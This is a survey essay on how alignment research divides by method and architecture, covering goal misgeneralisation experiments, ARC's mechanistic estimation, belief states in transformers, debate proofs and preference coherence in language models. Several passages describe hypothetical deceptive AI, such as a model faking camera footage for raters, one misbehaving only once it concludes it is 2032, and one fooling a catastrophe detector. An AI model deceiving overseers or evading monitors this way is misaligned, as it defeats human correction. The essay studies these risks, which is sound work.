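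In the original result, the agent might have been heading for the wall rather than just running to the right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went through every time, which fits "run to the right" and not "go to the wall". But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference. That part had apparently learned a different substitute for the coin than the part that chooses actions.

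In another test, an agent trained to reach a yellow line in a maze was then offered a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training had not determined whether colour or shape mattered.

These experiments confirmed that a network can keep its skills and appear to pursue the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that they don't show that any network was a mesa-optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues had defined an optimiser by what goes on inside it, while CoinRun shows only what the agent does. An agent could run to the right because it searches through plans and compares them, or because it has learned a collection of habits.

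In the newer work, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) went beyond showing that this can happen and tried to predict which goal an agent would end up with. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape in small mazes, most of them first on one object and then on another. They then had each agent choose between two objects in 276 pairings. If an agent's preferences are coherent, one can give every object a score and predict the choices from the scores. This worked for 89.73% of the pairings they held back for testing, although nothing in the training required the agents to have consistent preferences between unfamiliar objects.

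Brown and Young found that goals from the first stage of training often survived the second, and that shape usually mattered more than colour, whereas Langosco's agent had preferred colour. The mazes, objects and networks were different, so the results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that one experiment isn't enough to establish a general rule about colour and shape. Brown and Young also built a mathematical model of how preferences develop during training. They judge it by how well it fits the agents' behaviour, so it still belongs in the column for experiments.

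One can also study the problem by proof. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally defines a training environment that is ambiguous between two goals, and includes a lemma that training in such an environment may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. The lemma refers to goals, environments and a training process and doesn't require the agent to be a neural network, so it is best coded as architecture-neutral. Because the lemma establishes only that training may produce such an agent, one still needs experiments like CoinRun to find out how often it does.

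### A language-model experiment with a proof in it

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, cite both the 2019 argument and the CoinRun experiments and turn to language models. Most of their tests use Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google. They put either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" in front of multiple-choice science questions that were otherwise identical.

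The researchers first taught the model to answer as one of two characters. "Alice" answers questions labeled A correctly and refuses those labeled B, and "Bob" does the reverse. After this stage, the model used each name about half the time. They then applied reinforcement learning to A questions only, rewarding correct answers. The model almost always became Alice. Its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on A questions and fell from 0.40 to zero on B questions. When they trained on B questions instead, the model became Bob and refused the A questions.

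The questions were the same, so training had changed which character answered and had not made the model forget any science. Larger models, including one with 27 billion parameters, showed the same overall pattern. In another version, which used years as labels, training on 2025 questions and then on 2026 questions improved the model's accuracy on each year in turn, but its accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero.

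Barzdukas and colleagues also prove a result about an idealised version of this process. In this version, the model is a mixture of fixed characters, and training can change only how often each one answers. Each character has a score, and a higher score gives it a larger share of the answers. Under gradient training, a character's score changes at the rate *w* × (*r* − *R*), where *w* is its current share, *r* is its average reward on the training questions and *R* is the average reward of the whole mixture.

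Suppose Alice and Bob each answer half the time, and that on A questions Alice earns 0.6 on average and Bob earns nothing. The mixture then earns 0.3 on average. Alice's score rises at a rate of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and Bob's falls at the same rate. As Alice's share grows, the average reward rises towards hers, while Bob's reward stays below the average. The proof shows that the share of every character that earns less than the best one shrinks towards zero. The calculation doesn't depend on how the characters treat B questions, so training can't protect them.

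This paper gets two entries in the grid. The claim about the idealised mixture has a proof, and the claim about Gemma has an experiment. Both go in the row for the current paradigm, because the mixture is meant as a simplified picture of a language model under reinforcement learning. The proof doesn't establish that Gemma behaves like such a mixture, since training a real network could change the characters themselves.

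The experiment suggests the picture is roughly right, with one mismatch. Accuracy on A questions should about double when Alice goes from answering half the time to always answering, but it rose by only a little over half. Barzdukas and colleagues attribute this to their accuracy measure, which always took the model's most likely answer and so exaggerated small imbalances between the characters. When they sampled answers at random in a preliminary test, accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.60.

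Barzdukas and colleagues call their models "existence proofs" that a model can succeed in training and still behave badly elsewhere. On the grid, these are experiments. The researchers acknowledge that the experiments are artificial, because they deliberately taught the model the refusals that later appeared. The results show what training can select once such characters exist, but not whether ordinary training would create them.

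From 2019 to 2026, the main method in this line of research changed from informal argument to experiment, and some people added proofs. Apart from the one general lemma, all of the work was about systems of the current paradigm. If "prosaic" meant "experimental", research on learned optimisation would have become prosaic only when Langosco and colleagues trained their first agent, even though it had been about trained networks from the start.

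### Other ways to divide the field

Ngo, who objected to classifying research by its author's goals, proposed two useful distinctions other than architecture and method for judging which research is likely to help prevent misalignment. One is whether researchers try to understand what happens inside an AI system or only how it behaves. The other is whether the research concerns the worst a system might do or its average performance.

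Ngo's axes separate research that the three-by-three grid puts together. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out what computations a network performs. AI control develops safeguards that should work even if a model tries to get round them. Both mostly involve experiments on current models, so they would usually share a cell in the grid. Ngo classifies interpretability as research on internals and control as research on behaviour, and he places control further towards the worst case. His first axis also separates the 2019 paper, which defines an optimiser by its internals, from the CoinRun experiments, which observed behaviour.

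The reverse happens with agent foundations. Ngo puts it next to mechanistic interpretability because both are about how a mind works on the inside, although agent foundations is largely architecture-neutral theory and mechanistic interpretability is mostly experiments on neural networks. He admits that the exact placements are subjective. One reader liked his axes but wanted to add two more. The same reader thought he put too much emphasis on understanding deep learning, since it might be better to find a different path to AI that people understood from the start. This objection is about architecture, which neither of Ngo's axes measures.

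## Can today's neural networks be studied by mathematics?

People have proved theorems about neural networks for decades. For alignment, the harder question is whether anyone can prove something useful about the large trained networks that companies use.

Today's neural networks are already mathematical objects. Each is a long chain of multiplications, additions and simple fixed functions, and anyone who has its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can write down every step. But a large model has billions of weights or more, and gradient descent finds their values without producing an explanation for them.

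ARC, the organisation Christiano runs, tries to predict a network's behaviour by analysing its weights. Adam Shai and his colleagues tested an existing theory of prediction on small transformers. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras prove theorems about debate between AI systems, a method they hope developers will use in training.

### Christiano's research method in 2021

In 2021 Christiano described how he did alignment research. He wanted a way to train machine-learning systems that would be safe whatever the facts about neural networks turned out to be. As in his earlier work, he proposed methods and tried to refute them, rejecting any for which he could tell a plausible story in which it produced an AI that deliberately deceived its developers and resisted correction.

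One method Christiano rejected trains a model to predict what a set of cameras will show after each possible plan. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the plan whose video they like best. In his story, the model comes to understand the world better than the raters do. It finds a plan that tampers with the cameras and shows people a convincing fake, which they rate more highly than any real outcome. He didn't know whether this would ever happen, but he saw no contradiction in the story, so he kept looking for a better method.

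The stories had to survive criticism too. In one of them, an AI predicted everything by simulating the world at the level of atoms. Christiano noticed that this was impossible, because the simulation would have to include the computer running it. He changed the story so that the AI reasoned at a higher level that was still unfamiliar to people, and he concluded that the basic problem remained.

This is conceptual work on the current paradigm. A critic would attack it by finding a hole in a failure story, or a method that survives all of them. Christiano preferred to start on paper because he could often think of a failure faster than he could find out how an algorithm behaved in practice. He guessed he had a 25–50% chance of finding a method with no plausible failure story. He also thought there was a good chance, perhaps 50%, that no big theoretical insights were coming and only empirical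 work would matter, so he wanted people to do theoretical and empirical work in parallel. He did not expect to end up with a proof of safety.

ARC still thinks about the worst case. *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in the Shallow Review survey of the field, also lists the worst case as the "target case" for the agenda it describes. Since 2025, however, ARC has had a narrower goal that it can pursue with proofs and measurements.

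### Predicting a network's output without running it

Researchers usually estimate how a network behaves on average by running it on random inputs and averaging the results. If a single run has a standard deviation of 1, the average of *N* runs typically misses the true value by about 1/√*N*. Reducing the error to 0.01 therefore takes about 10,000 runs, and reducing it to 0.001 takes about a million.

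Rare events take many more runs to observe. If an event has a one-in-a-billion probability on each run, there is still a 37% chance that nobody has seen it after a billion runs.

Such small probabilities matter because they can rise sharply when the inputs change, as Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, argued in *Low probability estimation* (2025). He gives the example of a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could show it fake newspapers, but a capable model might notice inconsistencies. Hilton suggests randomising whatever the testers can't get right, such as the name of the president, so that a tiny fraction of the inputs would be convincing. The testers would then only have to estimate how often the model would misbehave across all the inputs, without having to find a convincing one.

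ARC's *Competing with sampling* explains how developers might use such an estimate. They would build a detector, perhaps out of other AI systems, that marks each of a model's outputs as catastrophic or not. They would then search for the kinds of input that make a catastrophe most likely, and train the model to make one less likely on those inputs. The search and the training both require estimating a very small probability. A model smarter than the detector might fool it, which is a separate problem.

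ARC's alternative to running the model is mechanistic estimation, which means working out the average output from the weights. For example, suppose a single artificial neuron multiplies its two inputs by 3 and 4 and adds the results. If the sum is positive, the neuron outputs it, and otherwise it outputs zero. This step is called a ReLU and is common in real networks.

If the inputs are independent random numbers from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the sum also follows a bell curve, and its standard deviation is √(3² + 4²) = 5. A standard formula gives the neuron's average output as 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. Somebody who ran the neuron 100 times and averaged the outputs would typically be off by about 0.3.

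Knowing the structure helps even more with rare events. ARC imagines a detector that reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold. Suppose each condition holds once in a million runs, and analysis of the model shows that the three are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then one in 10¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million runs, while waiting to see a catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸.

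### The matching sampling principle

ARC conjectures that mechanistic estimates can always do at least as well as sampling. It calls this the matching sampling principle.

Let *M* be an architecture, such as a network with a certain number of layers, and let θ be its parameters. The network takes a context *c* and a random input *x*. Let *A*(θ, *c*) be its average output over all *x*, and *V*(θ, *c*) the variance of that output. An estimator *G* of *A* takes θ, *c*, a tolerance ε and advice π, which describes the network's structure.

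The principle holds that every architecture has an estimator, and every θ has advice no longer than a constant multiple of the length of θ, such that for every ε:

- *G* takes at most a constant multiple of the time needed to run the network 1/ε² times.
- The average over *c* of [*G*(θ, π, *c*, ε) − *A*(θ, *c*)]² is at most ε² times the average over *c* of *V*(θ, *c*).
- *G* is mechanistic.

With ε = 0.01 and a variance of 1, the estimator has about as much time as 10,000 runs would take, and its typical error must be at most 0.01. Sampling achieves the same error in the same time.

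The context *c* is there to keep the advice from simply containing the answer, as it could in ARC's first version, which had no context. With many possible contexts, the advice has to help with questions that nobody chose in advance.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, the estimator may not assume that cases it hasn't checked resemble those it has. Suppose a network has 1,024 possible inputs, and a crude analysis of its structure suggests that its average output is zero. The estimator checks 100 inputs, and the network outputs 1 every time. Somebody who treated these as a sample would conclude that the average is about 1. A mechanistic estimator would answer 100/1,024, or about 0.1, because it keeps the estimate of zero for the other 924 inputs until it finds a structural reason to change it. If the network does always output 1, ARC expects that a short explanation exists,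 but the estimator needs that explanation to give the right answer.

This seems perverse for an ordinary network, but it makes more sense for one that might behave well only when tested. ARC doesn't want to conclude that such a network is safe just because it has been safe so far.

ARC believes the principle because it thinks a surprising average must have a cause. For example, a rough analysis might suggest that a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 half the time, when it actually does so 49% of the time. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. The cause might be that only the first ten bits affect the output and, by chance, 49% of their 1,024 combinations give a 1. Given advice on which bits matter, the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations and get the exact answer in fewer runs than sampling would take.

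In that example, the estimator still has to do a lot of checking, because nothing more systematic explains the 49%. This is why ARC claims only that mechanistic estimates can match sampling in every case. It hopes that an estimator that achieves this will do much better on trained networks, because they contain a lot of structure.

Advice is only useful if someone can find it, so ARC has another version of the principle, in which a second algorithm tracks the network's training and builds up the advice along the way. That algorithm may take at most a constant multiple of the training time. If it took exactly as long as training, developers would pay twice as much, which ARC considers a small price for avoiding a catastrophe.

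The matching sampling principle is architecture-neutral because it covers any function with parameters. ARC even discusses the case in which *M* can run any computer program for a limited time. The principle is unproven and one of its terms is undefined, so the argument for it is conceptual work. ARC's interest in it is still prosaic, since ARC wants to apply it to trained neural networks.

### What ARC has proved about untrained networks

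*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) proves a result about neural networks themselves. The networks are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which each neuron takes a weighted sum of all the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed function, such as ReLU, to that sum. The width, *n*, is the number of neurons in a layer. The weights are random, as they are before training starts.

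The goal was to estimate the average output of a particular network when its inputs are drawn from a bell curve. The calculation for a single neuron is no longer exact after the first layer, because ReLU outputs don't follow a bell curve and neurons that share inputs have correlated outputs.

Wu and colleagues therefore track summary statistics called cumulants for each layer. First-order cumulants are the neurons' average outputs, and second-order cumulants are their variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants are all zero for an exact bell curve, so they measure departures from one. The algorithm starts with the cumulants of the inputs and calculates each layer's cumulants from the previous layer's. It approximates the fixed functions with polynomials and ignores cumulants above some order *K*. In a wide random network, the ignored cumulants matter little, and the mean squared error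 shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*n*^*K*.

Running the network once takes about *n*² operations for each layer, so sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm reaches a mean squared error of the same order in time proportional to *n*/ε², which is faster by a factor of *n*.

The theorem assumes that the weights are independent and random, that the number of layers stays fixed while the width grows without limit, and that ε² shrinks at least as fast as 1/*n*². It also requires the fixed functions to be polynomials, which ReLU isn't. Wu and colleagues think they could remove this restriction with more work. Because the theorem is about what happens as networks get wider, it gives no guarantee for any particular width.

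To check realistic widths, they built random ReLU networks 256 neurons wide and ran each one about 17 billion times to get nearly exact answers. With two hidden layers, their best algorithms beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000. With four, the factor was around 10 to 100. With eight, the algorithms began to do worse than sampling when they tracked cumulants up to the fourth order.

These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In actual running time the algorithms often lose, because nobody has made a serious effort to optimise the code.

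The theory did help Wu and colleagues design the algorithm. Their error analysis showed that the simplest version would go badly wrong when the same neuron appeared more than once in a cumulant, so they made two adjustments. Without these, the error stopped shrinking as networks got wider, which the analysis had predicted.

They also tested the algorithm on rare events, by estimating how often an output neuron's signal would exceed a high threshold. The algorithm used about as much computation as 5,695 samples, and with that many samples, ordinary sampling was useless for events much rarer than one in 5,695. The algorithm's relative error was under 30% for events as rare as about one in 570,000.

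The estimates are differentiable, so one can also train with them. Wu and colleagues trained a small network this way to imitate a random network twice as wide. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suspect that the estimates became less accurate as training made the small network less random.

These results have two entries in the grid because the theorem is a proof about the current paradigm and the tests at width 256 are experiments on it.

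### How far this gets with trained networks

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, because every network starts out with random weights. The next step would be to update the estimate each time training changes the weights. ARC expects this to be much harder, because a few specific high-order cumulants can become very important in a trained network, and the present method discards them.

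ARC's *AlgZoo* shows how hard even tiny trained networks are to study mathematically. It is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. ARC spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

The smallest of these networks has ten parameters and handles lists of two numbers. Its output is a linear function of the inputs within each of six regions, so the researchers could analyze each region separately. From the weights alone, they calculated that the network would make a mistake about once in 13,000 tries, very close to the rate they measured. This approach doesn't scale, because the number of regions grows exponentially as networks get deeper.

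A network with 32 parameters that handles lists of three numbers is right 98.5% of the time, and ARC believes it more or less understands why. The next network it studied closely has 432 parameters, handles lists of ten and is right 95.3% of the time. The researchers found neurons that keep track of the largest number so far, or of the largest number apart from one they leave out. They learned enough from this to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But they couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to their own design. They also couldn't use what they had learned to estimate the trained network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does. ARC said that doing so would be a major breakthrough and set it as a public challenge.

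ARC has also run experiments on language models. Hilton describes tests on transformers with one to four layers and roughly a million parameters. The rare event was the model's top prediction being a particular word, such as "tree". The researchers chose words with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and gave each method about as much computation as 100,000 runs.

The best methods used importance sampling, which means choosing inputs that make the event more common, then correcting for that choice. If an input is 1,000 times more common in the new collection than in the original, each event it produces counts as a thousandth of an occurrence. Importance sampling doesn't require an explanation of how the network works. ARC's methods that used the model's internals did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling. The best of them used only the last layer,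 so the result doesn't show how well a fuller analysis would do. After these experiments ARC went back to simpler networks.

In 2025, ARC reported substantial progress, but not a full solution, for networks with two layers of weights where only the second is trained. ARC also studies how to find structure in networks and turn it into advice, but one of its researchers writes in a 2026 overview on ARC's site that it doesn't have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand". ARC has also started a public contest to improve its algorithms for random networks. None of this work yet gives a useful estimate for a language model that people use.

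### Objections to ARC's programme

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, left very sceptical of its agenda and published a series of posts about the obstacles it faces. One of his main objections is that some facts have no explanation inside the network. A language model predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because that is how people write, and no analysis of the weights could derive this from first principles. So somebody has to decide which facts to accept without explanation. If "the model behaves well when asked" is one of them, the method could miss a model that is only pretending to behave well.

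Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC now has a clearer answer about which facts to accept without explanation. ARC once considered accepting facts such as "a queen is worth nine pawns", but it now aims to explain everything that follows from the rules of a purely computational system like chess. It would accept only facts about data from the outside world, and prefer the simplest ones that account for the model's performance. It would therefore prefer a fact like "Obama follows Barack" to "this model always behaves well", which is about as complicated as the model itself.

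ARC's overview adds a reason to treat the data and the model differently. Training may have shaped the model to look good to people, and perhaps to fool them, but nothing has shaped the world's data in that way. So researchers can learn about the data from samples and still insist on a mechanistic analysis of the model. The distinction seems reasonable, but ARC has spent little time on it. Another ARC researcher conceded to Matolcsi that the problem can't be avoided, because any model worth worrying about will have learned from real data.

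Matolcsi also asked how an explanation of limited size could cover the right things. An algorithm that looks for the most useful explanation of a model's performance might leave out deception, because deception contributes little to that performance. Christiano answers that nobody should have to choose what to include. For a network with a trillion parameters, he hopes for a single explanation of about the same length that describes all the structure training put there. The estimator would handle any unstructured detail, and could examine more of it if given more time. Avoiding the choice in this way requires a much more ambitious explanation.

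Cryptography raises a different difficulty. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of its code reveals anything except what the program does. If a network's weights could be scrambled in the same way, then in the worst case we couldn't efficiently learn how the network works by reading them. This is one reason ARC wants to watch the whole training process.

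Another critic argued that alignment isn't in the network at all, because the same action can be helpful or harmful depending on what people meant and on the circumstances. On this view, even a full explanation of the weights wouldn't settle whether a model was aligned. ARC's plan does need a separate account of which outcomes are good. According to the overview, this is the most neglected part of the agenda, and ARC has recently spent very little time on it.

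Christiano, ARC's executive director, divides its programme into two bets. The first is that everything a network does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than training the network, and he gives this less than even odds. He guesses that ARC has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete, and that its work over the next few years would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. He also expects that if the approach is going to fail, ARC has a good chance of finding out within six to 12 months.

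### Belief states in transformers

ARC started with networks and looked for mathematics that would describe them, while Shai and his colleagues started with computational mechanics, a mathematical theory older than transformers. It concerns what anyone must keep track of to predict a sequence as well as possible.

The sequences come from a hidden Markov process, a source that moves between states. The current state determines the probability of each symbol and of each next state. An observer sees the symbols but not the states.

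For example, a machine might emit 0, then 1, then the result of a coin toss (0 or 1), and repeat this forever. Its hidden states are Zero, One and Toss. An observer who arrives at an unknown moment gives each state a probability of 1/3.

Suppose the first symbol is 0. Zero always emits a 0 and Toss does so half the time, so the machine was in Zero with probability 2/3 and in Toss with probability 1/3. It has since moved to its next state, so it is now in One with probability 2/3 and in Zero with probability 1/3. The table shows what an ideal observer would believe after a few short sequences.

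| Symbols so far | Zero | One | Toss | Chance that the next symbol is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The last two rows give the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for the one after it. After 0, 1, the machine is about to toss the coin, and the symbol following the toss result is certain to be 0. After 1, 0, the chance of a 0 in that position is only 1/4. An ideal predictor therefore has to remember more than the odds of the next symbol.

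Because the three probabilities add up to 1, every belief is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. This machine produces a handful of points, but other processes produce infinitely many, which can form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Anyone who knows the process can calculate the pattern without looking at a neural network.

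In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the next symbol of a three-state process whose ideal beliefs, plotted as points in a triangle, form a fractal. They then gave the network many sequences, and for each one they calculated the ideal belief and recorded the network's residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. They looked for a linear map from those numbers to points in the triangle. The mapped points reproduced the fractal, which became clearer as training went on.

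Shai and colleagues also tested a process in which different beliefs can give the same odds for the next symbol, as in the last two rows of the table. The network kept those beliefs distinct, although the researchers had to combine several layers to see the whole pattern. This is stronger evidence than the fractal alone, because a network that stored only its next prediction would have merged those beliefs.

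The mathematics of ideal beliefs applies to any good predictor, including a person working by hand, and one can derive the triangle and its points by proof. The researchers had to run an experiment on the current paradigm to find the pattern in a transformer, because the theory doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find a near-ideal predictor or that a linear map will be enough to read its beliefs. The programme is prosaic to the extent that it assumes advanced AI will consist of networks trained in much the same way.

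Later mathematical work took the transformer's architecture into account. An ideal observer updates its beliefs one symbol at a time, while a transformer's attention layers process a whole sequence in parallel. Piotrowski, Riechers, Filan and Shai (2025) worked out how this restricts an attention layer's updates, and used the result to explain the patterns they found partway through small transformers. Shai and Paul Riechers also write, in a description of their project for MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, that networks trained to predict the next token "decompose their world into parts, and discover abstractions".

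This method is hard to apply to models in use, mainly because nobody knows the hidden process behind human writing. The researchers could predict the fractal because they had chosen the process themselves. For ordinary text, they would have to guess the hidden states before they could calculate a pattern to look for. Even if they found the pattern, that alone wouldn't establish that the network uses it to make predictions.

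### Debate as a problem in complexity theory

Research on debate applies proof to the training method instead of the network. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in 2018. AI systems argue before a human judge, and training rewards whichever one persuades the judge. The hope is that exposing a lie will be easier than defending one, so that a person can judge answers they couldn't have found themselves.

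Complexity theory, which studies how much time or memory a problem requires, can make this precise. Suppose two debaters disagree about the result of a calculation with a million steps, and the judge has time to check only one step. The judge asks both what the calculation looked like halfway through. If their answers differ, at least one of them made an error in the first half. If their answers match, the error that explains their disagreement must come later. Each question halves the part in dispute, so after 20 questions the debaters disagree about a single step, which the judge checks.

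The 2018 proposal showed that debate could in principle settle very hard questions, but it allowed the honest debater to do an exponential amount of computation, which no real system could do. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed debates in which the honest side needs only polynomially many steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. (A polynomial such as *n*² grows far more slowly than an exponential such as 2^*n*.) Their results also cover calculations that involve some randomness, as one would expect if some steps depended on human judgement.

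These results hold only if the honest debater can find the flaw in a bad argument. In an obfuscated argument, the flaw is too hard to find. A dishonest debater might offer an argument with 1,000 steps, one of which is false, and nobody can tell which. If the honest debater has to pick one step for the judge to examine, it has a one-in-1,000 chance of picking the false one.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras addressed this in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). In their protocol, one AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only has to give a probability that each is true. The prover can then object that particular estimates are too high or too low, and the debate continues on one of the smaller claims.

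The estimator can now handle the 1,000-step argument without finding the flaw. It gives each step a probability of 99.9%, which is right on average, since one step in 1,000 is false. If the conclusion needs every step and we treat the steps as independent, its probability is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. The prover can't easily rebut this estimate, because it can't identify the false step either.

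An honest prover can lose because of the same arithmetic. If all 1,000 steps are true and an estimator gives each a probability of 99.9%, each estimate is off by only a tenth of a percentage point, but the conclusion's estimated probability drops to 37%. The protocol therefore works only for stable arguments, meaning those where small errors in the estimates make little difference to the conclusion. An argument that rests on several independent lines of evidence is more likely to be stable than one long chain. Under assumptions of this kind, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras prove that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent.

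Debate is prosaic because developers would use it to train neural networks, but the theorems about it don't mention networks. They describe the debaters by their computing power, so they would apply equally if the debaters were programs of some other design. The theorems therefore count as architecture-neutral proofs under the grid's rule.

Despite the proofs, researchers still need experiments to find out whether the questions people care about have stable arguments, how often human judges get even the small claims wrong, and whether training finds the winning strategies. The theorems are about the best way to play, but gradient descent might produce debaters that play badly or exploit the judge's habits. A language model could also argue honestly throughout training and then behave differently in use, where nobody is arguing against it.

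## Can ideas from agent foundations be tested by experiment?

Researchers can run experiments on ideas about agents in general, just as they can study neural networks by proof. They have done so with four ideas from agent foundations or close to it, which concern coherent preferences, shutdown, decision theory and the concepts that different learners form.

A finding about language models goes in the grid's row for the current paradigm, even if the idea behind it does not assume a particular architecture. So it is unclear how much the finding counts for or against the idea.

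### Coherent preferences

Decision theorists often describe an ideal agent by a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number so that the agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers. For a finite list of outcomes, such a function exists if the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

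An agent that breaks the second rule can lose money for nothing. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If it starts with C, it will pay a penny to swap C for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C. It now has what it started with and is three pennies poorer. Because of arguments like this, some people expect more capable agents to have more coherent preferences.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such coherence in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They then asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer, and the model had to answer "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options.

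There are 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes, so the researchers asked about only some of them, concentrating on pairs that seemed close. They then fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome varies from one occasion to the next along a bell curve. If outcome *x* has average utility μ(*x*) and variance σ²(*x*), the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

Φ( [μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)] / √[σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)] ),

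where Φ is the standard function that converts a distance along a bell curve into a probability. For example, if the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time.

Numbers fitted to some of a language model's choices predicted the rest more accurately as the models got larger. If the choices had no order, the numbers would be useless for prediction. Cycles like the one with the pennies also became rarer, and in the largest models they made up less than 1% of the triples the researchers sampled. A model that tossed a coin for each pair would produce cycles in a quarter of triples, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles.

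Mazeika and colleagues found other signs of a utility function. Larger models gave a gamble a utility closer to the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. GPT-4o and a smaller version of it gave similar rankings when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors or relabelled the options.

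Some of the preferences were disturbing. The researchers calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They add that the model might deny any such preference if asked directly.

### Do these preferences depend on how people ask?

The forced choice between "A" and "B" had no option for rating two outcomes as equally good. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries on a four-point scale, which required it to lean one way or the other, and on a five-point scale, which added a neutral midpoint. GPT-4o favoured some countries over others on the four-point scale, much as Mazeika and colleagues had found, but chose the midpoint in every comparison on the five-point scale.

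A forced choice can detect some kinds of indifference. Mazeika and colleagues noticed that models without a clear preference often pick the same letter whichever outcome it stands for. If a model always answers "A", averaging over both orders of the outcomes gives each one 50%, which correctly records indifference. The utilities also fitted the choices better after this averaging.

But Khan and colleagues compared each pair of countries in both directions too, and the four-point scale still produced a ranking. It may have picked up slight leanings that have an effect only when GPT-4o can't choose a tie. Or developers may have trained GPT-4o to say that all lives are equal, in which case the neutral answers would be misleading. Comparing the two scales doesn't show which explanation is right. Khan and colleagues also averaged ratings, whereas the earlier work fitted curves to choices, so they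 reproduced its broad finding but not its exact calculation.

An experiment can instead require a model to carry out its choice. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) did this with 20 models, using pairs of tasks or questions. In one experiment, a model could convert either a shorter or a longer list of temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius, or write either fewer or more crossword clues. When the work was of similar length, models were usually more likely to choose the shorter version of a tedious task than of a less tedious one. This difference was larger in more capable models.

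The models also chose between questions that people had asked on the website Quora. Cycles became rarer as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.67. However, some weaker models strongly favoured whichever option came first or second, which creates cycles. After Wang and colleagues removed six such models, the correlation was −0.60, and the trend was no longer statistically significant when they compared only the models' rankings. In a separate experiment with work tasks from different industries, removing seven models left a correlation of −0.25, which could easily have arisen by chance.

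Wang and colleagues prefer the results that include all the models, because they consider a model incoherent if its choices depend on the position of the options, whatever the reason. But the earlier study treated the same pattern as a way of expressing indifference, which is coherent. The measured link between capability and coherence therefore depends partly on how researchers interpret a model that keeps answering "A".

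### One ranking or several?

A preference that is stable on average may still reflect several different rankings. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven models with public weights. They asked which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two cities was larger and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. They used 50 items per topic and asked each question in four wordings, with the two options in both orders.

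The test relies on a rule called strong stochastic transitivity. If a model chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it should choose A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. Choices based on a single ranking satisfy this rule if the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every item. Almost all combinations of model and topic broke the rule by more than such noise could explain.

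In one case, the open model GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Chawla and colleagues suggest that such a model switches between several rankings, each of which is coherent.

Voting shows how individually coherent preferences can combine into a cycle. If a third of voters rank the options A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. A language model's preferences might form a cycle in the same way, because many people wrote its training text.

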